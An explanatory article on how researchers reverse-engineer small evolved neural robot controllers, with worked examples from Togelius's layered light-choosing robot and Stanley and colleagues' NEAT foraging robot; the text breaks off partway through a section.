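# Reverse-engineering evolved neural networks: how they implement learned behaviour, and how their solutions compare with designed ones

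## Evolved neural controllers and what it takes to explain one

A neural controller is an artificial neural network that turns an agent's sensor readings into movements. The agent may be a wheeled robot, a simulated animal in a grid world, or just a mouth that opens and closes. In an evolved controller, an evolutionary algorithm, rather than an engineer, sets the strengths of the connections. The algorithm scores a population of candidate networks, copies the better ones with random changes, and repeats. Alan Turing suggested in the 1950s that adaptive machines might be too hard for people to design and that mutation and selection could produce them instead. The first experiments with autonomous robots did not begin until the early 1990s, according to Floreano and Keller (2010), in *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection*.

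Most of these networks have fewer than fifty neurons, and a researcher can print out every connection. They are still hard to explain because nobody chose any of the connections for a purpose. In *Evolutionary Autonomous Agents*, a review for neuroscientists, Ruppin (2001) points out that the link between the network and the behaviour is very difficult to work out, even though the experimenter has complete knowledge of both.

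### A controller small enough to work out by hand

Suppose a robot has two sensors. The first reads 0 in open space and 1 when it touches a wall. The second reads 0 in the dark and 1 in bright light. Both feed one hidden neuron (a neuron that is neither sensor nor motor), which feeds one output neuron that sets the forward speed. A neuron multiplies each incoming activity by the weight of its connection, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and limits the total to between 0 and 1.

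Let the wall sensor reach the hidden neuron with weight +1 and the light sensor with weight −0.6. The hidden neuron has no bias for now, and it reaches the output with weight −1.2. The output has a bias of 1, so the robot drives at full speed unless something slows it. Near a wall (0.8) in half-light (0.5), the numbers run as follows:

- hidden neuron: 1 × 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5
- speed: 1 − 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.4

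With the light off, the hidden neuron rises to 0.8 and the speed drops to 0.04.

The sign of a weight decides whether the connection raises (positive) or lowers (negative) the activity of the receiving neuron. If the light connection were +0.6, the hidden neuron's sum in the same half-light would be 1.1, capped at 1, and the robot would stop. Signs also multiply along a path. In the original robot, light lowers the hidden neuron's activity and the hidden neuron lowers the speed, so light makes the robot go faster. A wiring diagram with one wrong sign can therefore describe a robot that behaves differently, even if every connection is in the right place.

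This network is feedforward, so activity runs only from sensors to motors, and the same readings always give the same speed. A recurrent network has loops. Suppose the hidden neuron has a connection to itself with weight +1.5 and a bias of −0.2, and is updated step by step. In the dark and in open space it stays at 0, and the robot drives. If something then triggers the wall sensor for a single step, the hidden neuron jumps to 0.8, then goes to 1.5 × 0.8 − 0.2 = 1 and stays there. The robot now stands still in open space, with the same weights and sensor readings as when it was driving. Full light brings the neuron back down, from 1 to 0.7 to 0.25 to 0, and the robot drives again.

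Real controllers use smoother functions than a cut-off and have many more loops, but the same principle applies. *Challenges and Opportunities of Evolutionary Robotics* (2007), a review, attributes the appeal of recurrent networks for control to this mixing of recent state with current input, and notes that evolutionary algorithms work equally well on networks with or without recurrence.

### Finding the weights without choosing the mechanism

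Six numbers (four weights and two biases) describe the looped robot completely. An evolutionary algorithm treats such a list as a genome. It starts with a population of random lists, builds a network from each, lets the network drive the agent for a fixed time, and gives it a score, called its fitness. Lists with higher fitness are more likely to become parents, which the algorithm copies, often after swapping sections between two of them. It then alters a few numbers in the copies at random (mutation) and tests the new population. In Ruppin's worked example, 100 agents live for 150 steps each, mutation shifts 2% of the weights by up to 0.6 in either direction, and a run lasts 10,000 to 30,000 generations.

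In 1984, the neurophysiologist Valentino Braitenberg published a thought experiment that shows how blind the process is. *Evolution of Embodied Intelligence*, by Floreano, Mondada and colleagues, retells it. Simple robots drive about on a tabletop, and some fall off. Someone who need not understand how the robots work keeps picking one from the table and building a copy, occasionally making a mistake such as reversing the polarity of a connection. If the reversed connection happens to keep a robot away from the edge, that robot stays available for copying and its wiring spreads.

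A fitness function rewards a result, however the network achieves it. In one early experiment that Floreano and Keller describe, a small round robot had two wheels and eight distance sensors, six on one side and two on the other. The algorithm bred populations of 80 networks for moving efficiently through a looping maze, and in fewer than 100 generations most of them drove without collisions. The robot could drive in either direction, and the score did not favour one. But the best robots in every population drove with the six-sensor side in front, because those that went the other way ran into corners more often.

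No one designs the mechanism of an evolved controller, but people choose the sensors, the type of neuron, the fitness score and often a series of increasingly difficult tasks. These choices can determine whether anything useful evolves.

### When a behaviour counts as learned

Here, a behaviour counts as learned when the same sensor reading leads to a different action after experience, which means the agent must have stored something. The looped robot meets this minimal condition, though one would hesitate to call it a learner. It has no reward signal (an input indicating whether its last action turned out well or badly), so nothing ties the change to an improvement. The border between learning and other changes in behaviour is not sharp. In *The Dynamics of Associative Learning in Evolved Model Circuits* (2007), Phattanasri, Chiel and Beer recalled a simulated walker whose gait steadily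 improved over its first few steps simply because its rhythms took time to settle, and asked whether that was learning too.

They set their own networks the simplest task they could devise that required an agent to learn an association. There are two foods with different smells. In one environment only the first food is edible, and in the other only the second is. The agent smells a food, opens or closes its mouth, and then receives a reward signal. An agent that stores nothing can follow only four rules: always open, always close, open for the first smell only, or open for the second smell only. Two smells and two environments make four situations, and each rule is right in two of them, so all four rules score 50% on random sequences.

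To do better, the agent needs one bit of memory to record which of the two environments it is in. One trial is enough to set this bit, since smell, action and reward together identify the environment. If the agent bites the first food and gets a negative signal, the second food must be good. An agent that ignored smell and stored only whether opening or closing its mouth was the better choice last time would also use one bit, but it would still earn 50% on random sequences. With three foods, each of which might be edible or not, there would be eight possible environments, and the agent would need three bits.

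The usual view is that an agent stores the bit in its weights. A connection is plastic if its weight changes during the agent's life according to a rule, so that experience changes how the network is wired.

The bit can also be stored in ongoing activity, as it is in the looped robot. Any internal memory in a fixed-weight recurrent network has to take this form, because the weights never change during the network's lifetime. Phattanasri and colleagues evolved such networks to solve the food task, and they argue that learning is a property of behaviour and that its mechanism has to be investigated in each case. A network with plastic connections may also store memories in its activity. *Born to Learn* (Soltoggio, Stanley and Risi, 2017), a review of evolved networks with plastic connections, lists as an open question whether memories are stored in the connections, in patterns of activity or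 in both.

The third place is outside the network. In the "road sign" task, a robot drives up a corridor, passes a signal on the left or the right, and must later turn to that side at a T-junction. A feedforward network can manage this by steering towards the signal while it is visible and then following the nearest wall, so that the robot's position in the corridor records which side the signal was on. Carvalho and Nolfi (2016), in *Cognitive Offloading Does Not Prevent but Rather Promotes Cognitive Development*, made the task harder, with two signals, two junctions, four destinations, and random variation in the starting position and corridor lengths. Their best feedforward robot reached the correct destination in 71.7% of trials, compared with about 25% for blind guessing. The best robots with internal memory reached 92.8% and 96.3%. These figures are for the best of ten runs per design,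 and over all the runs the designs did not differ significantly. The task involves no reward signal during the robot's life, so it tests memory more than learning. A researcher who found no stored signal in the feedforward network would still be wrong to conclude that the robot had kept no record of it.

### Methods for taking a controller apart

The most direct method is to read the wiring by listing the connections with their signs, discarding those that never have any influence, and tracing the rest from sensor to motor. Husbands, Harvey and colleagues (1997), in *Artificial Evolution*, did this for a camera robot that evolved to approach a white paper triangle and ignore a rectangle. Its genome specified three circular patches of the camera image as inputs, but only two affected its behaviour. This method works well on small feedforward networks. Loops make it harder, because a connection's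 effect then depends on the current activity of the rest of the network.

Recording means logging the activity of each neuron while the agent behaves. Floreano and colleagues recorded from a robot that had to return to a charging area before its simulated battery ran out. They found a neuron whose activity varied with the robot's position and orientation but not with the battery level, and compared it to cells in the rat hippocampus that carry information about place. This kind of recording establishes a correlation, but it doesn't show whether the robot uses that neuron to steer.

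A lesion, also called an ablation, removes a neuron or a connection to see what behaviour is lost. If a researcher cuts the loop in the toy robot, the robot still slows down near walls but no longer stands still after a knock, so the loop carries the memory. The classic weakness of the method is redundancy. Suppose the toy robot had two identical hidden neurons, both at 1 after a knock. The speed would be 1 − 2.4, cut off to 0. With either neuron gone it would be 1 − 1.2, which is also cut off to 0, so a researcher who removed one at a time would conclude that neither matters. As a remedy, Ruppin describes lesioning many combinations of neurons and calculating the individual contributions that best predict the results. For the more complex controllers, the calculation also had to include joint contributions from groups of neurons. Lesions can also be too coarse to reveal much. *Neuroevolution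 of a Recurrent Neural Network for Spatial and Working Memory* (2021) reports that a maze robot's performance suffered significantly when any one of the evolved sets of weights (input, recurrent or output) was removed, which locates the ability only in the network as a whole.

Clamping holds a neuron at a chosen activity to see what behaviour follows, which provides the causal test that recording lacks. The toy robot never moves when its hidden neuron is clamped at 1, and it drives into walls when the neuron is clamped at 0. Aharonov-Barki, Beker and Ruppin (1999), in *Emergence of Memory-Driven Command Neurons in Evolved Artificial Agents*, used clamping on simulated foragers and found a single neuron that made the agent explore when held active and graze when held silent, wherever the agent was in the arena.

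The last method maps a network's attractors, the states of activity into which it can settle. The researcher fixes the inputs, works out where the activity comes to rest from every starting point, and repeats this for each input. In the dark, the toy robot's looped neuron climbs to 1 from any value above 0.4 and falls to 0 from any value below it, so it has two resting states and can store one bit. Under full light, only the resting state at 0 remains, which is why light erases the memory. Phattanasri and colleagues drew such maps for their evolved circuits, and *A Population-Level Analysis of Neural Dynamics in Robust Legged Robots* (2023) applies related methods to walking controllers trained by reinforcement learning, which uses rewards, rather than by evolution. The maps are limited because inputs often change before a network settles, and the path its activity was taking then matters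 as much as the resting state it was approaching.

### Three questions, and a comparison

Which parts matter, what they compute, and why evolution arrived at them are separate questions, and one can be answered correctly while the next is still in doubt. Husbands and colleagues report that the triangle robot turns while its two image patches receive the same input and drives straight when the inputs differ, which locks it onto the triangle's sloping edge. Floreano and colleagues, describing the same group's work, write that the two patches become active together for the triangle and one after the other for the rectangle. This is hard to reconcile with the first account, which implies that the robot should keep turning when the patches agree. The two accounts agree on which parts matter but differ on what they compute. The first is presumably more reliable because it comes from the people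 who built the robot.

Dissection alone cannot answer the third question. In *What Can Neuroevolution Tell Us About Biological Evolution?*, a set of lecture slides, Miikkulainen (2026) warns that some structures, like the human tailbone, are remnants of earlier stages and serve no present purpose. Other features have a reason that lies outside the network. The maze robots of Floreano and Keller settled at about half their maximum speed and got no faster in another 100 generations. The experimenters needed a new experiment on the whole robot to find out why. When they forced the robots to drive faster, the robots crashed more, because their sensors refreshed only every 300 milliseconds and detected the walls too late.

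Evolved controllers are not always simpler than designed ones. Floreano and Keller cite simplicity as an argument for evolving them, because evolution searches a larger and less constrained space of solutions. Floreano and colleagues started their robot experiments expecting much simpler circuits than engineers usually conceive. But their first success, the maze robot, was more complex than hand-designed circuits for similar behaviour, since it used feedback connections between its motor neurons to get out of some corners.

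"Simpler" is therefore a comparison, and it needs a stated designed solution to the same task, meaning a mechanism that a person wrote down, built, or said in advance they would have built. It also needs a measure, because a circuit may have fewer neurons but more loops. The comparison has to be fair, too. Aharonov-Barki and colleagues wrote their own program for the foraging task, and the evolved agents outscored it. But the program was designed without memory, and where the agents could not sense their own position, the researchers attributed the agents' advantage to the memory they had evolved. The scores show the value of memory in that task, but not how an evolved forager would compare with a designed one that also had memory.

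## A robot that learns which of two lights is the right one

In 2003 Julian Togelius, then a master's student at the University of Sussex, evolved a simulated robot that learns by trial and error which of two coloured lights to drive to. The learning part of the controller has ten connections, and Togelius's explanation of how it works uses only three of them, so a reader can check it with a pocket calculator. Togelius described the work in a dissertation, *Evolution of the layers in a subsumption architecture robot controller* (2003), and more briefly in a paper, *Evolution of a Subsumption Architecture Neurocontroller* (2004).

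### Two lights and three reward values

The robot moves around a square arena 200 units wide, which contains a red light, a green light and ten rectangular obstacles in random places. It is round, 10 units across, and drives on two wheels at up to 5 units per step. One light sensor responds only to red and another only to green, and both detect light only within about 28 degrees of straight ahead. Three infrared sensors detect obstacles. If the robot hits an obstacle, it stops completely.

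In each trial one light is right and the other is wrong, but their appearance doesn't show which is which. The robot gets this information from three further inputs. A red contact sensor is positive when the robot touches the red light and zero otherwise, and a green contact sensor does the same for the green light. The reward signal is positive when the robot touches the right light, negative when it touches the wrong one, and zero otherwise.

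After every touch, both lights jump to new random positions, so remembering where they were doesn't help. A trial lasts 400 steps, and the score is the number of right touches minus wrong ones. Red is the goal in half of the trials and green in the other half. As in the food task of Phattanasri and colleagues, always choosing the same colour does no better than chance, and a single touch is enough to set the one bit the robot needs to remember.

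### Evolving one layer at a time

Togelius organised the controller as a subsumption architecture, a scheme that the roboticist Rodney Brooks invented in the mid-1980s. Each layer of such a controller handles one behaviour. Higher layers can steer or override lower ones, and no layer depends on those above it. Brooks's robot Genghis had six layers and could stand up with only the lowest one active. As far as Togelius knew, people had always wired such layers by hand. Togelius evolved each layer as a small neural network and called the method layered evolution.

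The robot has three layers:

- The bottom layer drives to a light. It has four inputs (the two light sensors, a constant value of 1, and a "conditional" input that selects the light), three interneurons, as Togelius calls hidden neurons, and two outputs for the wheels. The robot rotates until a light comes into view, and the light then speeds up the slower wheel, which straightens the robot's path towards it. A high value on the conditional input dampens the signal from the green light, so the robot goes to red.
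- The middle layer avoids obstacles. It connects the three infrared sensors and a constant input directly to three outputs. Two are wheel speeds, and the third, when it exceeds 0.5, disconnects the bottom layer from the wheels.
- The top layer learns. It has four inputs (the two contact sensors, the reward signal and a constant), two interneurons and one output, which feeds the conditional input of the bottom layer. If this output is high the robot drives to red, and otherwise it drives to green.

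The two lower layers have fixed weights, and only the top layer has plastic connections. Togelius first evolved the bottom layer, supplying the conditional input from outside. He then froze it and evolved the middle layer, then froze both and evolved the top layer. Each stage had its own fitness score. In every generation, the algorithm replaced the worse half of the 30 genomes with copies of the better half and mutated all but the best five, giving each gene a 5% chance of changing to a random permitted value. A genome's fitness was generally its lowest score from five trials, which made the scores less noisy. Each stage ran for 100 generations, and Togelius repeated it ten times.

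The experiment compared this method with three others, which differ in whether the controller is one network or several and whether the fitness score changes along the way.

| Method | Networks | Fitness score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monolithic | One | One throughout | No learning |
| Incremental | One | Task gets harder | Reached the selected light in an empty arena, then lost the ability when obstacles appeared |
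| Modularised | Several, evolved together | One throughout | Managed lights and obstacles, failed once learning was included |
| Layered | Several, evolved in turn | One per layer | Solved the full task |

The monolithic network had nine inputs, six interneurons and two outputs, and evolution could make each connection either fixed or plastic. Over ten runs its average score stayed around zero, and the typical robot circled or stood still. Togelius then made red the right light twice as often as green, a set-up taken from Tuci, Quinn and Harvey, so a robot could score points just by approaching red. Most of the evolved robots then moved crudely towards red, but they did not learn. Three networks evolved together from scratch did no better. When the lower layers had already been evolved and frozen, there were good learners after five generations, and scores stopped rising after about thirty.

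The comparison somewhat favours layered evolution, which had 100 generations for each of three layers, while the monolithic network had 100 in total. Togelius concedes that a critic could also object to the size of the single network, and that he had not tried recurrent networks. But the monolithic runs made no progress on learning, so modestly longer runs seem unlikely to have succeeded.

Togelius also tested whether the strict separation of layers limited the robot's performance. The algorithm started from finished controllers and could add connections from higher to lower layers for another 100 generations, but the scores did not improve. The dissertation takes this as support for the view that the layered design is optimal for the task, while the 2004 paper calls it only a weak indication. The second reading is safer because a search that starts from a finished layered controller may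 never reach a very different design.

### Four rules for changing a connection

Every connection in the learning layer follows one of four rules that Floreano and Mondada introduced for a real robot in *Evolution of Plastic Neurocontrollers for Situated Agents* (1996). Floreano and Urzelai's *Evolution and Learning in Autonomous Robotic Agents* describes that experiment, in which a robot with three neurons had to drive around a looping corridor without collisions. The genome specified each connection's sign, rule and learning rate, but not its strength, which started each life at a random value between 0 and 0.1. The evolved robots could steer within the first few movements of each life, and their connections kept changing after their behaviour had stabilised.

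Let *w* be the strength of a connection, *x* the activity of the neuron that sends the signal and *y* the activity of the neuron that receives it. At each step the rules give these changes in strength:

- plain Hebbian: Δ*w* = (1 − *w*)*xy*
- postsynaptic: Δ*w* = *w*(*x* − 1)*y* + (1 − *w*)*xy*
- presynaptic: Δ*w* = *wx*(*y* − 1) + (1 − *w*)*xy*
- covariance: Δ*w* = (1 − *w*)*d* if *d* is positive and *wd* otherwise, where *d* = tanh(4(1 − |*x* − *y*|) − 2)

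The plain Hebbian rule strengthens a connection when both neurons are active. It cannot weaken one if activities lie between 0 and 1, as they did in the original experiment. The postsynaptic rule also weakens the connection when the receiver is active and the sender is silent. Its formula simplifies to *y*(*x* − *w*), where *x* is the sender's activity, *y* is the receiver's activity and *w* is the connection's strength. This moves the strength towards the sender's activity whenever the receiver is active. The presynaptic rule simplifies to *x*(*y* − *w*) and weakens the connection when the sender is active and the receiver is silent.

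The covariance rule depends on how similar the two activities are. The function tanh squeezes any number to between −1 and 1. When the activities are equal, *d* is tanh(2), or 0.96, and the connection grows. When they differ by 0.5, *d* is tanh(0), or 0, and the connection stays the same. When they differ by 1, *d* is tanh(−2), or −0.96, and the connection shrinks towards zero. Two silent neurons count as similar, so the rule strengthens the connection between them, which matters a great deal for Togelius's robot.

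The formulas above follow *Evolution of Adaptive Synapses* (Urzelai and Floreano, 2001). The dissertation lists the same four formulas but swaps the names "postsynaptic" and "presynaptic". This mistake doesn't affect the circuit below, which uses neither rule.

Floreano and Mondada multiplied each change in a connection's strength by a learning rate between 0 and 1, and a separate gene fixed the connection's sign. Togelius dropped the sign gene and used an update factor from −2 to 2. A negative factor reverses a rule, so that a covariance connection weakens when its two neurons have similar activity. Togelius's neurons also apply tanh to their summed input, so their activity can be negative. The reward arrives as the activity of an ordinary input neuron, so it can affect learning only by exciting or inhibiting other neurons.

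### The evolved switch

Togelius describes an evolved controller whose learning layer relies on three connections, all to or from the same interneuron. Two are "covariance negative" connections, one from the reward input to the interneuron and the other from the interneuron to the output. The third is a plain Hebbian connection from the constant input to the interneuron.

At the start of a trial the output is zero, so the robot drives to green. If green is right, the reward is positive and the robot carries on. If green is wrong, the reward goes negative for a moment and the following happens, according to Togelius:

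1. The covariance connection from the reward input becomes stronger and the interneuron becomes active.
2. The interneuron's activity strengthens the Hebbian connection from the constant input. Because that input is always on, it keeps the interneuron active after the reward signal has returned to zero.
3. The sustained activity strengthens the connection from the interneuron to the output.
4. The output settles at a positive value and stays there, so the robot drives to red for the rest of the trial.

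The network stores one bit, which light is the right one, in the strength of the Hebbian connection. It starts with green as the right light. Only a negative reward can switch it to the other light, and it can't switch back.

### Which part of the connection is negative?

The published account gives rules and signs but no strengths or update factors, and "negative" could describe either the strength of a covariance connection or its update factor. The reconstruction below works through both readings by hand, with invented numbers, to show which is more plausible. It assumes a reward of −1, 0 or +1, leaves out the second interneuron, and starts the Hebbian connection at exactly zero.

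Suppose first that the strengths are negative and the update factors positive, and that both covariance connections are at −0.5 when the robot touches the wrong light. The reward is −1, so the interneuron receives −0.5 × −1 = 0.5 and its activity is tanh(0.5), or 0.46. The output is then tanh(−0.5 × 0.46), or −0.23, and the robot keeps driving to green. The output has the same sign as the reward because both connections are negative.

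The strengths would also no longer be negative by then. While the robot drives to its first light, the reward, the interneuron and the output are all zero. Because these values are similar, the covariance rule pushes both connections up towards 1. With an update factor of 1, a single step takes a strength of −0.5 to −0.5 + 1.5 × 0.96, or about 0.95. Once both strengths have reached 1, a negative reward drives the interneuron to −0.76 and the output to −0.64. The Hebbian connection then also turns negative and holds them there, so the robot always drives to green from then on, even when red is right.

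An update factor close to zero, around 0.01, on the first connection could avoid this problem, because the connection's strength could then still be negative when the robot arrives. But this would not be dependable. Each life starts with random strengths, and the genome has no gene for their sign, so the connection would start negative in some lives and positive in others.

Now suppose that the update factor of the reward connection is −1, and that the other two connections have factors of +1. Let both covariance connections start at 0.1. During the quiet approach, the reversed rule drives the reward connection down from 0.1 to −0.77, −2.5 and −5.8 in three steps, and further after that. The ordinary covariance rule raises the output connection to about 1. If red is the right light, the trial then runs as follows:

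| Event | Reward | Hebbian connection after the step | Interneuron | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching green | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Touches green (wrong) | −1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Next step | 0 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Touches red (right) | +1 | 1 | −1.00 | −0.76 |
| Next step | 0 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.64 |

This matches the reported behaviour. One negative reward takes the output from zero to a lasting positive value, and every connection that Togelius says grows stronger either does so or is already at full strength. The positive reward for touching red disturbs the output for one step but does not erase the memory, because the Hebbian change contains the factor 1 − *w*, which is zero once the strength *w* has reached 1. After that, neither positive nor negative rewards can change the strength.

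If green is the right light, the first touch brings a positive reward. The interneuron goes to −1.00, and the Hebbian connection falls to −1 and keeps falling, which holds the output below zero. The bottom layer steers to green unless its conditional input is high, so the robot keeps collecting green lights. The reconstruction differs slightly here from the published account, in which the output stays at zero.

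"Negative" therefore most likely describes the update factor, and only that of the reward connection. If the output connection also had a negative factor, its strength would decrease in the same way during the approach, and an active interneuron would push the output to −1. "Another" presumably means another covariance connection rather than another negative one. The genetic encoding also supports reading "negative" as the sign of the update factor, since that is the only sign the genome can specify for a plastic connection in these networks.

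The reconstruction also reveals a gap in the explanation, because the default state is unstable if the Hebbian connection starts even slightly above zero. With a starting strength of 0.01 and an update factor of 1, the constant input slightly excites the interneuron, which strengthens the connection, and the strength reaches 0.70 within seven steps. The robot would switch to red before touching anything. No other connection can suppress the interneuron, because the reward and both contact sensors are at zero during the approach. A much smaller update factor would slow the drift, but also the switch that Togelius describes as quick. The real network must have had some feature that the description omits, perhaps in its starting strengths or in how the program limited them.

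### The association Togelius expected

Togelius had not expected a feedforward plastic network to learn this task at all. The design the dissertation describes as the natural one has a direct connection between a contact sensor and the reward input. If the red contact sensor and a positive reward are active together, the connection between them grows, and the network has associated red with reward. This is textbook Hebbian learning. A complete version would have to handle four events:

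| Light touched | Reward | Right light |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Positive | Red |
| Red | Negative | Green |
| Green | Positive | Green |
| Green | Negative | Red |

The evolved network does not use the contact sensors. It does not need them because the robot always tries the green light first, so a negative reward nearly always means that it has just touched green. The designed version would get this information from a sensor. In the 2004 paper, Togelius calls the result "very different" from what a person would have designed, and much simpler.

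However, as Togelius points out, one input cannot connect to another in a feedforward network. This architecture therefore ruled out the expected form of association, so the result cannot show that evolution favours switches over associations.

With the simpler mechanism, the robot can switch from one light to the other only once. If red is right at first and green becomes right halfway through the trial, the robot will touch red, receive a negative reward and keep driving to red. In the reconstruction, this happens because a negative reward pushes the Hebbian connection towards 1, and it is already there. Togelius acknowledges that the network could not learn a new goal in mid-trial. The right light never changed within a trial, so the fitness score did not reward this ability.

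The published account implies a second weakness, which Togelius does not mention. If green is right and the robot accidentally touches the red light on the way, the reward goes negative, the switch flips, and the robot drives to the wrong light for the rest of the trial. A network that used the contact sensors would learn from the same accident that green was right. Such accidents were possible, since some evolved versions of the light-seeking behaviour could end up circling both lights. In the reconstruction, earlier touches of green may prevent this failure by driving the Hebbian connection below zero, depending on the exact update factors.

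The contact sensors are not necessary for re-learning either. A switch that flipped in both directions on every negative reward would follow the goal back and forth and would recover from the accident after one more wrong touch. The evolved circuit has no path for flipping back. Togelius left open whether a feedforward plastic network could evolve one.

Later work suggests that feedforward networks can re-learn. Yaman, Iacca and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Plasticity for Autonomous Learning under Changing Environmental Conditions*, evolved learning rules for a foraging agent with 6 inputs, 20 hidden neurons and 3 outputs. Green items were good and blue ones bad for the first 5,000 steps, and the values reversed at the start of each of the three seasons that followed. The best rules let the agent adapt each time. Learning was easier for this agent than for Togelius's robot because it received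 reward signals for individual movements, not just for contacts. These signals also directly determined whether the learning rule strengthened or weakened a connection for a given combination of neuron activities.

Changing goals have since become common in such experiments. In *Big Brains and Changing Environments*, Heesom-Green, Shock and Nitschke (2026) evolved foragers in a world where the colours of edible and poisonous food change with the season, in some conditions to colours the agent has never met, so a one-way switch would be of little use. They were studying the evolution of brain size, and measured how large the networks became and how well they foraged, but did not trace their circuits.

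### How simple is the evolved circuit?

Togelius describes a small circuit, with three connections and one interneuron, from one of the many controllers that ten evolutionary runs produced. Neither account gives the number of other controllers that used the same switch, or shows whether some defaulted to red or used the contact sensors. The one-paragraph description covers three of the layer's ten connections. The other seven may be idle, or one of them may keep the default state stable.

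Togelius reports no lesion test, though one could check his explanation. If it is right, cutting all four connections from the contact sensors should not change the score. Without the reward connection, the robot should drive to green in every trial. Without the Hebbian connection, the output should rise for a single step after a wrong touch and then fall back to zero. Togelius's software displayed connection strengths and activities while the robot moved, so his explanation probably rests on watching the network run. Such observation is good evidence for the order of events but weaker evidence that the listed connections are sufficient.

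The designed solution is vaguer still, because Togelius did not build or specify it and recalled it only after seeing what had evolved. Either mechanism would take only a few lines as a program. Togelius makes a similar point about the field in general, judging that a person could have hand-coded any behaviour evolved by then without much trouble. The evolved mechanism looks simpler when compared with a person's first idea for a different neural mechanism, one that can do more.

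Most of the simplification took place before the learning layer began to evolve. Togelius had divided the task into driving, avoiding and learning, and had the learning layer communicate with the rest through a single number. Two evolved networks already turned that number into a path around obstacles to a light of the chosen colour. The learning layer received only clean signals for contact and reward, with no view of the arena, and had to produce one bit. Togelius considers the objection that these inputs and outputs are too abstract, and replies that they get their meaning from the robot's contact with its world through the layers below. That reply is fair, but it also means that the three connections explain how the robot chooses a light, while the 18 connections of the bottom layer and the 12 of the middle layer steer it there. When the monolithic network had to evolve all three abilities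 together, Togelius found no learning circuit to analyse.

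## A robot that stops foraging once it has eaten poison

Togelius obtained a learning circuit only after dividing the task into layers. In the same year, Stanley, Bryant and Miikkulainen (2003), in *Evolving Adaptive Neural Networks with and without Adaptive Synapses*, evolved single networks that steer a robot to food and change its behaviour after one bad outcome. They ran the experiment with plastic connections and with fixed weights to find out whether a robot needs plastic connections to adapt. The fixed-weight networks evolved faster and more reliably. Their typical solution relies on a loop on one motor output and, to a lesser extent, on the walls of the arena.

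### Eight items, all food or all poison

The robot starts in the centre of a field with eight items placed at random. All eight are the same type, A or B, and they are either all food or all poison. The robot can't tell which from the type, so it has to eat one item to find out. Its pleasure sensor then switches on for 20 steps of the 750-step trial if the item was food, or its pain sensor does if it was poison. The robot should eat the other seven items after pleasure and leave them alone after pain.

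The network has 13 inputs: five sensors for type A, five for type B, the pleasure and pain sensors, and a constant bias. Its three outputs are left turn, right turn and forward. Each network goes through eight trials, two for each combination of type and edibility. Before every trial, the program sets all activity to zero and returns all weights to their inherited values. The fitness is 32 + *e* − *p*, where *e* is the number of food items eaten over the eight trials and *p* is the number of poisonous items eaten.

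A robot that ignores pain and pleasure scores 32 on average, whatever else it does, because food trials and poison trials are otherwise identical. The theoretical maximum is 64, for eating 32 food items and no poison. But the robot has to taste one item in each of the four poison trials, so the best score it can reliably reach is 60.

Some networks scored higher. In *Efficient Evolution of Neural Networks through Complexification*, a dissertation that retells the experiment, Stanley (2004) explains that some robots occasionally did nothing for a whole trial. This gained one point if the items were poison and lost eight if they were food. In a large group of similar networks, a few were lucky enough to do nothing when the items were poison. Scores also varied by chance because the items were placed randomly in every trial. The researchers therefore counted a run as successful only if its best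 network scored 60 for several generations in a row.

### How NEAT grows a network

The algorithm was NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), which Stanley and Miikkulainen developed to evolve a network's wiring along with its weights. Every network in the first generation has each input connected directly to each output and no hidden neurons. For the foraging robot, that makes 39 connections.

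Mutation then gave a genome in this experiment a 5% chance of gaining a connection and a 0.5% chance of gaining a neuron. NEAT inserts a new neuron into an existing connection. It disables the old connection, links the sender to the new neuron with weight 1, and links the new neuron to the receiver with the old weight. The network then behaves much as it did before, and later mutations can put the new neuron to use.

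Growing the networks causes two problems. First, parents with different wiring are hard to combine, so NEAT gives every new connection a serial number that offspring inherit, and it lines up connections with matching numbers when it crosses two networks. Second, new structure usually lowers fitness at first. NEAT therefore groups networks into species by how many connections they share and how similar their weights are, and makes the members of a species share their fitness. A network with new wiring then competes mainly with similar networks, which gives evolution time to adjust its weights. The foraging runs had a population of 500 networks and a target of 20 species.

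### Five runs with fixed weights and five with plastic connections

All ten runs could evolve loops, but only five could evolve plastic connections. In those five, each genome carried four learning rules, and each connection used one of them. One rule left the weight fixed, and the other three were Hebbian, with evolved rates of growth and decay.

| | Fixed weights | Plastic connections |
|---|---|---|
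| Generations per run | 350 | 500 |
| Successful runs | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| First consistent solution in the best run | By generation 250 | By generation 350 |
| Typical behaviour after poison | Drives to a wall | Spins in place |
| Typical network without its hidden neurons | Still does the task, more slowly | Fails |

The success counts alone are weak evidence. If two of the ten runs were bound to fail for reasons unrelated to plasticity, both would fall in the plastic group by chance 22% of the time. The difference in speed is more convincing. Stanley reports that fixed-weight evolution needed significantly fewer generations to find a consistent solution, after accounting for restarts (*p* < 0.05).

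### How the fixed-weight robot stops eating

The robot's change of direction is proportional to the difference between its left-turn and right-turn outputs, so it drives straight when they are equal. In the solution that Stanley and colleagues describe, the left-turn output has a strong positive connection to itself, which keeps it active even when it receives little other input. The right-turn output is off unless an item is directly in front of the robot. When the robot eats poison, the following happens:

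1. The pain sensor switches on and strongly inhibits the left-turn output, which breaks the cycle of self-excitation.
2. If another item is straight ahead, the right-turn output is active. With no left turn to oppose it, the robot spins until it faces away from the items.
3. Both turn outputs are now off, and the robot dashes through the open space to a wall.

The steering rule also suggests how the robot finds food, if the right-turn output works the same way before the pain signal. The first two rows of this table are inferred, and the last two follow the published description.

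| Left-turn output | Item straight ahead? | Right-turn output | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | No | Off | Turns left, scanning |
| On | Yes | On | Turns cancel, drives at the item |
| Off | Yes | On | Turns right, away from the item |
| Off | No | Off | Drives straight to a wall |

Switching off one neuron thus turns approach into avoidance without changing the rest of the steering. The lesion supports this account, because the robot still does the task reliably with every hidden neuron removed. It does take longer, because it steers less accurately, so the hidden neurons mainly smooth its path to food. Stanley and colleagues do not report the more direct test of cutting the left-turn output's connection to itself.

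### A neuron with two resting levels

Togelius's robot stored its bit in the strength of a connection. The foraging robot uses activity instead, as the looped toy robot did. A single neuron with a smooth activity curve and invented numbers shows how strong a brief signal must be, and how long it must last, to have a lasting effect. The neuron's connection to itself has a weight of 8, and its bias is −4. If *y* is its activity and *I* is the total input from elsewhere, its activity at the next step is

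1 / (1 + e^−(8*y* − 4 + *I*)).

(Stanley's neurons multiply their input by 4.9 before applying the same curve, so the equivalent values there would be about 1.63 and −0.82.)

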